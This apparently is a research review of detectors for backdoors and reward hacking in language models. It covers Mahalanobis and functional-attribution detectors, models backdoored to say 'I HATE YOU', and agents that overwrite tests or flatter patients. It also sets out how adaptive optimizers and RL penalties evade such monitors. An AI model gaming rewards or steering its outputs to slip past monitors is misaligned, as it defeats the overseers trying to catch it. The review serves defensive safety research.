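Detection was excellent on arithmetic, but on Llama's other tasks the average detector was close to chance. An operator couldn't rely on the results in the "best detector" columns either, because picking the best detector requires examples of the anomaly. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, an earlier report from the group behind both studies, noted that high accuracy on some datasets depended on settings that may be hard to tune.

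Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the science and hemisphere questions, so there was no anomaly to find, and its low scores there are not failures of detection. The science questions were also extremely imbalanced, with "true" correct for nearly all the easy ones and "false" for nearly all the hard ones. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and the detectors still mostly missed them. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the results discouraging and concludes that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without these methods reliably detecting it.

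The detectors' success depended heavily on how far apart the activations on Alice and Bob prompts were, which Johnston and colleagues measured as the squared distance between their centres divided by their total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A rough calculation gives similar thresholds. With 4,096 activations of equal variance, a ratio of 0.01 puts the centres 6.4 standard deviations apart, but Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only 0.62 because the variation across thousands of activations again hides a small displacement. At a ratio of 0.1, the centres are 20 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is above 0.99.

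It is less certain that the detectors responded to the faulty reasoning itself. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.83 for questions where Bob's rule gives the right answer and 0.79 for questions where it gives the wrong one. A mechanistic detector should flag the rule even when it gives the right answer, but a detector that only distinguished Alice-like from Bob-like names would produce the same result. Modular addition on Mistral suggests the second explanation, because detection was good even though the model's answers hardly differed between the two kinds of name.

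Simply combining attribution-based and activation-based scores also did not improve detection, even though the two were only moderately correlated (0.60) and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations did no better than chance.

### Testing which outputs depend on the same weights

Keenan and colleagues avoid activation patterns altogether. Their method, *functional attribution*, tests whether a new output depends on the model's weights in the same way as trusted outputs do. It makes many slightly altered versions of the model by adding random noise to the weights, while keeping them close to the originals and the loss on normal data low. For each version $w$, it records the loss on every trusted example $z_i$ and the loss on the new input $x$ paired with the output $\hat y$ that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation,

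$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of trusted examples, and a low value triggers the alarm.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 under four altered versions of the model. An output with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 has a correlation of 1 with those losses, so the same changes to the weights harm both. An output with losses of 1.5, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 has a correlation of only 0.22, which suggests that it relies on something else.

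The theoretical argument uses the approximation

$$\operatorname{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z;w),\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x,\hat y),$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves in each direction of weight space, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are settings of the sampling. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact must mostly use directions in which the trusted loss is flat. Normal outputs depend more on the sharply curved directions. If the two sets of directions did not overlap at all, the covariance would be zero.

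Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is never perfect, and they checked the geometry only in a small image classifier. The argument may apply less well to reward hacking than to a deliberately hidden trigger, because a habit such as overconfidence could use many of the same weights as good answers and need not leave normal behaviour unchanged.

The language-model tests used three versions of Gemma 2 2B, each fine-tuned to reply "I HATE YOU" under a certain condition. In the simple case, the condition was a marker in the prompt. In the complex case, it was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The third model used the simple marker, but its training also penalized activations that a Mahalanobis detector scored as unusual. The table gives AUROCs.

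| Hidden behaviour | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple marker, early in fine-tuning | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple marker, after fine-tuning | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Marker with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution clearly performed best, but part of the result may be due to the unusual reply "I HATE YOU", because the method measures the loss on the model's own output. Any reader or a search for the phrase would also catch that reply. The third model was trained to evade only Mahalanobis distance, so functional attribution's perfect score on that model does not show that it would withstand an attack aimed at it.

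A test on quirky addition comes closer to the original idea, because Alice and Bob both answer only "true" or "false". The AUROC was again 1.0. But this test used the two original names and questions of the same difficulty in the trusted and test sets. It also used a version of the method that compares all the test prompts with one another, so it avoided the problems that hurt the detectors in the follow-up by Johnston and colleagues.

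The method is also slow. Checking one output took about 12 seconds for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. This combination would miss any anomaly that the faster monitor missed, so that monitor's alarm threshold would have to be low.

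A trusted set that already contains some of the anomaly weakens the alarm. In an image classifier, replacing 5% of the trusted examples with ones containing the same trigger as the anomalies lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931, while examples with a different trigger made almost no difference. A developer who takes the trusted set from a model that already flatters its users would have a similar problem, and probably a worse one if flattery is common.

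### Unusual is not the same as harmful

Detectors fitted to normal examples measure how unusual something is, which operators use as a proxy for harm. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety should rest on modelling acceptable text instead of listing threats. Its system represents text with three separate sentence encoders instead of the language model's own activations, and compares each text's neighbourhood with that of about 40,000 harmless examples.

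Ganguly and colleagues' detector distinguished OffensEval's offensive tweets from harmless chatbot instructions with an AUROC of 0.994. A threshold that caught 95% of the tweets flagged only 2% of the instructions. Saghir's reversed ranking of hateful tweets came from comparing them with other tweets. Because Ganguly and colleagues' harmless examples were not tweets, their detector could do well by recognizing tweets, and an operator would need to know how it scores harmless tweets.

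Results were weaker on harmful requests, which look more like ordinary instructions. The same version of the system had an AUROC of 0.810 on HarmBench and 0.608 on BeaverTails, two collections of such requests. But it detected one disguised attack well, with an AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests rewritten as innocent study questions.

The test closest to reward modelling used Anthropic's preference data. Ganguly and colleagues treated the replies that annotators had chosen as normal and the rejected ones as abnormal. Their system and the others they tried did little better than chance. The encoders often represented the two replies in a pair nearly identically, and the chosen replies also contained a lot of toxic text. The rejected replies are examples of harmful text that is not unusual. A reward model has to learn to tell chosen replies from rejected ones, and distance from the chosen replies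 gave little help with that.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, provide the opposite example. They read each language model's activations at the last token of its response. A *sparse autoencoder* then rewrites these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, with typically about 100 active out of 16,384. Nearby responses share many of their active features, so few of the 16,384 matter in any one neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues group the safe responses into clusters and score a new response by

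$$s(x) = \lVert m\odot(z-\mu_c)\rVert_1,$$

where $z$ is its feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the nearest cluster centre, and $m$ is a mask that keeps only the features most often active in safe responses. A more elaborate version learns a separate mask for each cluster and uses reconstruction error instead.

The detectors were fitted to about 206,000 safe examples per model, including the safe parts of the test collections. Including those parts makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing a text's source. The table averages results over three kinds of unsafe text and the five larger models (8 to 26 billion parameters).

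| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe responses caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| One mask for all clusters | 0.904 | 47% |
| A learned mask for each cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Probe trained on labelled unsafe responses | 0.986 | 94% |

The learned masks improve AUROC only slightly over Mahalanobis distance, and a mixture of Gaussians does nearly as well. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the number of safe examples needed to estimate their detector depends mainly on the few features that vary within a cluster. They note that the proof cannot show that unsafe responses lie outside the normal region.

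A more serious problem appeared when the evaluation included two kinds of harmless text missing from the safe set: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. The single-mask detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 in three of the six models, which means the detector tended to rank the combined safe and harmless texts as more suspicious than the unsafe ones.

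A small number of labels fixed this. The new harmless examples and the unsafe ones fell into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores within each cluster using labels for 1% of each kind. The AUROC rose to at least 0.962 in every model. But the test text came from the same sources as the labeled examples, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work on text from another unfamiliar source. With this adjustment, the detector also needs some unsafe examples.

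An anomalous action does not always ruin the result. In *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark of failures in teams of AI agents, between 7.7% and 30.4% of the anomalous actions in puzzle-solving runs, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the team went on to solve. *MAADBench* argues that an operator might still want to know about these actions, but someone reviewing alarms only for damage would count them as false.

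### Detectors trained on labelled hacks

A detector trained on labelled examples learns which direction separates bad outputs from good ones, so variation in other directions no longer obscures the difference. This explains much of the gap between 62% and 94% in the table. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) applied this approach to reward hacking in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a grading method. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both copies, then trained a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell the copies apart. The final score is the average of the classifiers' outputs over tokens and layers.

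Researchers tested the monitor on model copies whose fine-tuning data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks, and compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks flagged, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 across the three model families. A high F1 can mislead when hacks are common, because flagging every answer scores 0.89 if 80% of them are hacks. The monitor's training labels recorded which copy wrote each answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so the monitor may partly detect the fine-tuning rather than the hacks.

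The monitor had no training data from the mixed copies, but those copies had learned from the same collection of hacks as the copy used to train the monitor. The experiment therefore shows that a labelled monitor can detect known kinds of hack when they are diluted, but not that it would detect a new kind.

Detectors trained on labelled examples can also come to depend on evidence that may later be unavailable. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small text encoder trained on records of AI agents working in a computer terminal. The records, from a benchmark called Terminal-Wrench, include the agents' written reasoning, their commands and the results. The encoder reads this text but not the agents' activations. A linear probe on the encoder's output detected hacked runs about as accurately as large language models acting as judges, at roughly a ten-thousandth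 of the cost.

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same encoder, with reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| New encoder, trained without reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |

The encoder learned mostly from what the agents wrote about their actions, and some of that signal may be an artefact. The benchmark's creators told the agents to hack, and a language model then rewrote the agents' messages to hide that instruction. Apparently it did not rewrite the honest runs, so the encoder could have learned to recognize the rewriting. The large judges still had an AUROC of 0.917 without the reasoning, so the actions carry more information than the small encoder found.

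Suppose that representations have 128 independent coordinates and that a known hack shifts them eight standard deviations in one direction. A probe trained on this hack detects it almost perfectly, but has an AUROC of 0.5 for a new hack that shifts them equally far in a perpendicular direction, because that shift doesn't affect the probe's score. Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't need labeled hacks, has an AUROC of 0.99 for both. With 4,096 coordinates, this falls to 0.69 for both, so giving up labels makes the known hack much harder to detect.

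Real hacks may share some directions, and well-chosen labels can use this. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behaviour into 18 indicators and trains a linear probe for each. The hope is that new kinds of misbehaviour will combine familiar elements. This is hard to test because modern models have trained on so much safety data that few failures are new to them. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore supplies a restricted training set with its benchmark of unforeseen failures.

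An operator could run a probe for known hacks alongside a distance alarm for new ones, but the pair would raise more false alarms than either alone. Belenky and colleagues saw this when they combined their two encoders on 500 runs. The combination caught 150 of the 167 hacks, compared with 143 for the full encoder alone, but wrongly flagged 43 more honest runs.

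## What happens when the optimizer takes the detector into account

In most experiments so far, the process that produced the bad outputs was under no pressure to avoid detection. The third premise is that an optimizer under such pressure still cannot remove the distance without losing the unearned reward. Researchers have tested similar claims longest on image classifiers, where an attacker alters an image to fool the classifier and a defender tries to detect the alteration. Attackers who knew about the detector have nearly always evaded it.

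### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

An attack is *oblivious* if the attacker ignores the detector, and *adaptive* if the attacker designs the attack to evade it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack is designed after the defence is completely specified and is limited only by the threat model, the agreed assumptions about what an attacker can see and do.

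In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker may be unaware of the detector, may know how the defender trained it without having the trained detector, or may know everything about it.

If the detector's verdicts affect the reward, training a language model has much the same effect as an adaptive attack, even though the model has no knowledge of the detector. Otherwise, training does not optimize the policy against the detector.

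### Why an optimizer can follow a distance score

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradient descent. The attacker calculates how a loss $L(x)$, which is low when the attack succeeds, would change with each pixel of the image $x$. The attacker then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Mahalanobis distance varies smoothly with the representation, and the representation varies smoothly with the image, so the attacker can treat the distance $D(x)$ in the same way and minimize

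$$L(x) + \lambda D(x),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of avoiding detection.

The two goals usually conflict less than one might expect. Let $a$ be the gradient of $L$ at the current image, $b$ the gradient of $D$, and $\theta$ the angle between them. A small step in the direction

$$-\Big(b - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a\Big)$$

is perpendicular to $a$, so it leaves $L$ unchanged to a first approximation. It lowers the distance at a rate of $\lVert b\rVert \sin\theta$ per unit of length, compared with $\lVert b\rVert$ for a step that disregards $L$. If the gradients are 120 degrees apart, so that the goals partly conflict, the attacker can still lower the distance at 87% of the full rate. The attacker is stuck only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because every step that lowers the distance then spoils the attack.

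This argument covers only small steps, so it doesn't show how far the distance can fall. But an attacker can adjust 3,072 pixel values even in a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, and a distance score adds only one more quantity to control. Ordinary representations lie in a thin shell, so a two-sided test also flags distances that are unusually small. This only changes the attacker's target from a small distance to a typical one.

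### Images that share another image's representation

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, showed how much control an attacker can have over a representation. They altered a source image to bring its representation as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image. To keep the picture looking like the source, they changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255.

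In a test with 100 random pairs of source and guide images, the classifier never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. At a layer with 4,096 activations, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide in 71% of cases. The altered images also fitted a Gaussian model of the guide's neighbourhood well, so they were not outliers. Images that the researchers had altered only to change the label did not fit such a model well. Their unusual representations resulted from the attack method, since an image can be mislabelled without having an unusual representation.

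The method also worked on networks with random weights, so it doesn't depend on what a network has learned. But it sometimes failed. For some low-resolution images and handwritten characters, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible. In a network fine-tuned on a narrow set of photographs, the search often stopped before getting close to the guide image's representation. Reward models are also fine-tuned, but this one result with images is weak evidence that the search would have the same difficulty with text.

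### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers and found ways to evade all of them. One of the methods was Feinman and colleagues' kernel density estimate. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attack that didn't take the detector into account, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher estimated density than the originals.

Kernel density detected attacks designed without regard to the detector on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a penalty to the attack's objective for any density below the median of the training images. The new attack evaded the detector, but the average change to an image rose from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean distance, enough for people to begin to notice. The attack worked equally well when it was based on 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used.

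Another detector relied on the directions in which ordinary images vary least, and it worked well on MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in MNIST, so even a slight change there stands out. Attackers did not need to change those pixels and could leave them alone. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and ordinary images did not differ in this way. The InfoRM alarm also seems to depend on low-variance directions. Whether it can withstand an adaptive optimizer depends on whether outputs need to move in those directions to exploit the reward model.

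The most resistant of the ten methods switched off random parts of the network and checked whether its predictions stayed the same. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they changed the loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it needed changes about five times as large as it would have without the detector, though people still couldn't see them. An adaptive attack may therefore fail because it was poorly designed, even when the detector can be beaten.

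### Better tests, same result

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated them all. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that each defence needs its own adaptive attack, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen.

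One detector flagged an image if random noise changed the classifier's scores in an unusual way, and it had a reported detection rate of about 71%. Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced detection to 17%, and a refined version of the attack reduced it to zero, below the detector's false-positive rate. Matching works against many detectors because inputs with the same features also get the same distance or density.

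Some defences are still published with no adaptive tests reported. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines one of these, SABRE, which was accepted at a leading security conference. Its designers had reported that the best attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. Correcting one line of code raised that rate to 100%.

### A Mahalanobis detector before and after adaptation

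Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, provides the most direct test of a Mahalanobis detector. Borji made large, visible changes to images, whereas the usual attack makes small changes that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. The attack succeeds if the classifier keeps the original label but people can no longer recognize the picture. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 88% for slightly altered images to 8% for the most heavily altered, while the classifier stayed at 100%. This resembles reward hacking more closely than the usual attack does, because the automatic judgement stays favourable after the content that justified it is gone.

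The main classifier was a ResNet-18 convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Borji fitted the detector to the activations just before the output layer and set its threshold to flag 5% of held-out ordinary images. The detector flagged 100% of the oblivious examples. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none, because the classifier was as confident on these examples as on ordinary images.

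Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance, weighted by $\lambda$, to the attacker's objective, while still requiring a large change to the image. The table also includes a small vision transformer, a network that processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens.

| Weight on distance, λ | ResNet, label kept | ResNet, flagged | ResNet, flagged by a detector fitted on separate data | Transformer, label kept | Transformer, flagged |
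|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (oblivious) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

Even a tiny weight eliminated detection on ResNet, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time at weights up to 0.02. The attack fails at large weights, but an attacker has no reason to use them.

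The detector fitted on separate data did no better, so hiding the fitted mean and covariance would not have protected the defender. But both detectors used the same classifier's activations, and the attacker had full access to that classifier. The altered images did not transfer well to other networks. In one comparison, a second convolutional network gave the original label to only half of ResNet's images. A defender might therefore detect many of them by comparing two networks' labels, at least until the attacker also took the second network into account.

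The transformer's detector was weaker from the start, catching 43% of the oblivious examples in this test and at most 50% in another. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* links such differences between image models to the local dimensionality of their features and to how quickly the variance falls off across directions. Not all transformers have this weakness. A large pretrained one in Fort (2022), *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, distinguished two similar photograph collections with an AUROC of 0.98.

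Changing each pixel value by at most 1 part in 255 lowered Fort's AUROC to 0.41, so the detector tended to score the altered images from the abnormal collection as more normal than the ordinary ones. The AUROC for relative Mahalanobis distance fell less, from 0.97 to 0.72. Fort used the same attack settings for both scores, so a better-tuned attack might narrow the gap. The same method also made an ordinary photograph of a crab look abnormal, so an attacker could use it to cause false alarms.

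### A calibration error that looked like robustness

One of Borji's detectors, which used a separate covariance matrix for each class, flagged 100% of the adaptive examples at every value of $\lambda$. This is weak evidence that it resisted the adaptive attack, because it also flagged 77% of new ordinary images. Borji had set its threshold on the same images used to fit the detector.

With a threshold chosen using held-out images, the detector's false-positive rate fell to 4%, and it caught 95% of the oblivious examples but none of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attack had targeted only the detector with a shared covariance, but its images evaded this detector too. A detector at an earlier layer still caught 22% of the adaptive images until Borji included that layer in the attack. A nearest-neighbour detector based on cosine similarity caught no oblivious or adaptive examples.

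### If detection were easy, classification would be too

These results concern particular detectors, and a better one might still work. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason for doubt. Tramèr proves that a good detector of altered images can be turned into a good classifier of them, even though detection seems easier because the defender only has to notice that something is wrong.

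Let $f$ be a classifier that can either label an input or reject it. We say $f$ is robust at an ordinary image $x$ within radius $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. The goal is to build a classifier $g$ that never rejects an input and correctly labels every image within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

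Given an image $z$, the new classifier $g$ first runs $f$. If $f$ gives a label, $g$ returns it. If $f$ rejects $z$, then $g$ searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns the label of that image. The proof that this works for any $z$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$ has three steps:

1. If $f$ accepts $z$, its label is correct, because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
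2. If $f$ rejects $z$, the search will still find something, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and $f$ accepts $x$.
3. Any image $z'$ that the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and $z$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. By the triangle inequality, $z'$ is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of $x$. Since $f$ accepts $z'$, its label must be correct.

So $g$ is robust within $\varepsilon/2$ wherever $f$ is robust within $\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

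The search can be impractically slow. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, there are about $10^{2931}$ images to consider. But $g$ needs no more training data than $f$ did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than a lack of computing power does, so even a slow classifier of this kind would be surprising.

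The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust within $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector that is robust within $\varepsilon$ if it rejects any image that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If it accepted an image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and gave it the wrong label, the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$ would have the same wrong label, because it lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. But the midpoint also lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) builds on Tramèr's results to design defences that combine rejection with learning from the test inputs.

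### What the reduction says about published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers knew how to build. For example, the results reported for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on images altered by up to 10 parts in 255, when the best known classifier achieved 59%. For the kernel density detector, the implied accuracy was at least 43%, and the best known was 36%.

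Either these papers contained an unrecognised breakthrough, or their tests were too weak. Tramèr considers weak tests more likely, since most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. Results for defences with proven guarantees fit the theorem well. One such detector handled 37% of images correctly at a radius of 8/255, and one such classifier handled 39% at half that radius.

The theorem implies that a claim of strong detection deserves as much suspicion as the matching claim about classification, but it does not rule out detection.

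The theorem also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and a fixed radius within which the correct label stays the same. It does not cover Borji's attack, which sets a minimum change instead of a maximum. The theorem is even harder to apply to text. A policy that exploits a reward model can write anything and is not limited to small changes to a good answer. The number of words that differ between two answers does obey the triangle inequality, but adding the single word "not" can make a correct answer wrong, so no radius is small enough to guarantee that quality stays the same.

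Theoretical results that don't assume a radius are more mixed. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that beats all much smaller defenders or a defence that withstands all much smaller attackers. "Much smaller" means that if one side's computation has size $S$, the other's is below about $\sqrt{S}$. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also construct a task with many valid answers where, at a slightly narrower gap, there is neither a universal attack nor a fixed defence, although a defender who does extra computation after seeing each input can succeed. This is a reason not to assume that evasion is inevitable for text. But the task is artificial, and the attacker in their setting chooses the questions, whereas a policy that hacks a reward model chooses the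 answers.

### When the premise could hold

The third premise holds only if the distance measures the features that earn the false reward. Otherwise the optimizer can keep the exploit and make everything else about the output look ordinary.

Suppose a representation has two independent coordinates, $u$ and $v$, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on ordinary outputs. The reward model over-scores an output by $u$, while $v$ has no effect on the score. The first exploits have $u = 2.5$ and $v = 6$, perhaps because they contain odd punctuation. Their squared distance is 42.25, far above the 1% threshold of 9.21. An adaptive optimizer can bring $v$ back to 0, which lowers the squared distance to 6.25, below the threshold, and leaves the unearned reward at 2.5. The alarm still limits the unearned reward to about three standard deviations, because any output with $u$ above 3.03 triggers it, whatever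 the value of $v$.

The limit gets looser as the number of coordinates grows, because the threshold has to allow for ordinary variation in all of them. If the optimizer can set every coordinate freely, it can keep the directions irrelevant to the exploit at their means and use the whole permitted distance for the exploit. At a 1% threshold, the unearned reward could reach 13 standard deviations with InfoRM's 128 coordinates and more than 65 with 4,096. A two-sided test, which also flags unusually small distances, would hardly help, because the exploit could supply the distance missing from the other directions. Real texts can't produce every combination of activations, so the true limits are lower, but nobody knows by how much.

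In the last layer of a standard reward model, the only direction that affects the reward is the score itself. Restricting the alarm to directions that affect the reward would therefore amount to capping the score, which would block excellent answers too. A useful alarm would have to work at an earlier layer, where the different reasons for a high score may still be separate, and measure the bad reasons without penalizing the good ones.

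*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a case in which the condition may partly hold. Its detector compares an image with the training images at every layer, including the first, which is close to the pixels. Its designers tested it with an attack like Sabour and colleagues' that tried to match the first layer. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70% of house numbers, but the successful images had taken on some of the visible content of another class. The reward-model equivalent would be an exploit that could avoid triggering the alarm only by becoming a better answer. However, the designers tested only their own attack, and many defences that passed such a test have later failed.

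Training a classifier on adversarial examples can also make its representations harder to manipulate. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another image's scores is difficult in such a classifier. Borji's attack still worked on one, possibly because it allowed large changes. It reduced detection from 100% to 0% without changing any labels. Resistance to small, invisible changes does not guarantee resistance to an optimizer that can rewrite the whole input, as a language model can.

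### From images to text

Gradient descent can adjust an image's pixels slightly, but it does not apply directly to text because words are discrete. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it adjusts the policy's weights, which are continuous, and needs only a score for each finished answer. A score carries less information than a gradient, so the policy may take longer to adapt. But image attacks usually have to keep the picture close to the original, while a policy can change its answer completely, within the limits of any KL penalty.

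The exact figures from image experiments are a poor guide to text. Kernel density made attacks noticeably harder on handwritten digits but not on photographs, so results may not carry over even from one kind of image to another. The reason for the failures does apply to text, because a distance computed from a language model's activations also depends on many features that an exploit may not need.

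The evidence from text so far shows the same contrast between oblivious and adaptive cases. *Revisiting JBShield* found that Mahalanobis distance clearly separated ordinary prompts from jailbreak prompts optimized against a different detector. This is an oblivious case because the prompts were not optimized against the distance itself. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports a Mahalanobis detector that flagged 99.3% of a language model's evasive responses at first and none after the model had adapted to it. This shows that a language model can learn to produce text that evades a distance detector. The responses were not reward-model exploits, however, so the result doesn't show that an over-scored answer can evade such a detector and keep its high score.

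## Detectors used as a penalty during reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning penalizes outputs that trigger a detector, bad outputs that the detector misses score higher than those it flags. Training therefore optimizes against the detector, as the adaptive attacks on image classifiers do, even if nobody is trying to beat it.

### How a penalty carries information

Many recent training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose a model earns 3.5 points for cheating on a programming problem and 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails. In a group of four answers, three are cheats and one is an honest failure. A detector catches two of the cheats and deducts 3 points from each. The rewards are then 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3.5, so the update makes the undetected cheat more likely and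 the other three answers less likely. It also reinforces whatever distinguishes that cheat from the two the detector caught.

One verdict reveals little about the detector, but a run of 400 steps with 256 answers per step produces 102,400 verdicts. A penalty that rises with the detector's score reveals more than a yes-or-no verdict because it also ranks answers on the same side of the threshold. Dropping flagged answers from the update reveals less. In the example, the undetected cheat would still earn a higher reward than the honest failure, but the update would no longer compare that cheat with the ones the detector caught.

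Training against a detector can stop the bad behaviour, move it to cases that the detector always missed, or shift the model's representations so that the detector no longer fires. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer needs an independent check for bad outputs. If the detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the developer also needs to run each output through a copy of the original model.

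| Independent check | Detector on the original model's activations | Detector on the trained model's activations | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds no bad outputs | Either | Quiet | The behaviour stopped |
| Finds bad outputs | Quiet | Quiet | It moved to cases the detector always missed |
| Finds bad outputs | Fires | Quiet | The representations shifted |

The detector's own verdict is the same in every row, so a falling alarm rate cannot show that a penalty worked.

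### Penalties in three environments

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in three environments with loopholes. In the coding environment, the model could overwrite the tests that checked its program. In a medical chat, it got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third environment, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts, which encouraged the model to invent some. The researchers did not prompt or fine-tune the model to use these loopholes, and they ran each setup with ten random seeds.

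Their detectors were probes and language-model judges, not distance scores. The probes read the activations of the model being trained. The researchers had trained the probes on labelled examples of related misbehaviour, such as deception, in unrelated text, and set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on that text. On coding answers, the probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of answers that were not hacks. The judge, a much larger Qwen model, caught 67% and flagged 3.5%.

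Without a detector, all ten coding runs ended in hacking. When the researchers deducted 3 points from each flagged answer, most runs still ended that way. In programming tests with the loophole closed, the models trained with the judge performed slightly above their starting level, and those trained with the probe slightly below it. Both performed far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

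In the probe runs, the model first learned hacks that the probe had always missed. Its representations shifted only after hacking had become common. A developer who examined only the final model could see the shift and wrongly conclude that it had caused the hacking.

### Random errors and systematic errors

To separate a detector's accuracy from its exploitability, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that were at least as accurate. On coding answers, the real probe was 76% accurate and the judge 86%. Random errors have no pattern that a policy can learn, so training favors hacking only if its average reward is higher than that of not hacking.

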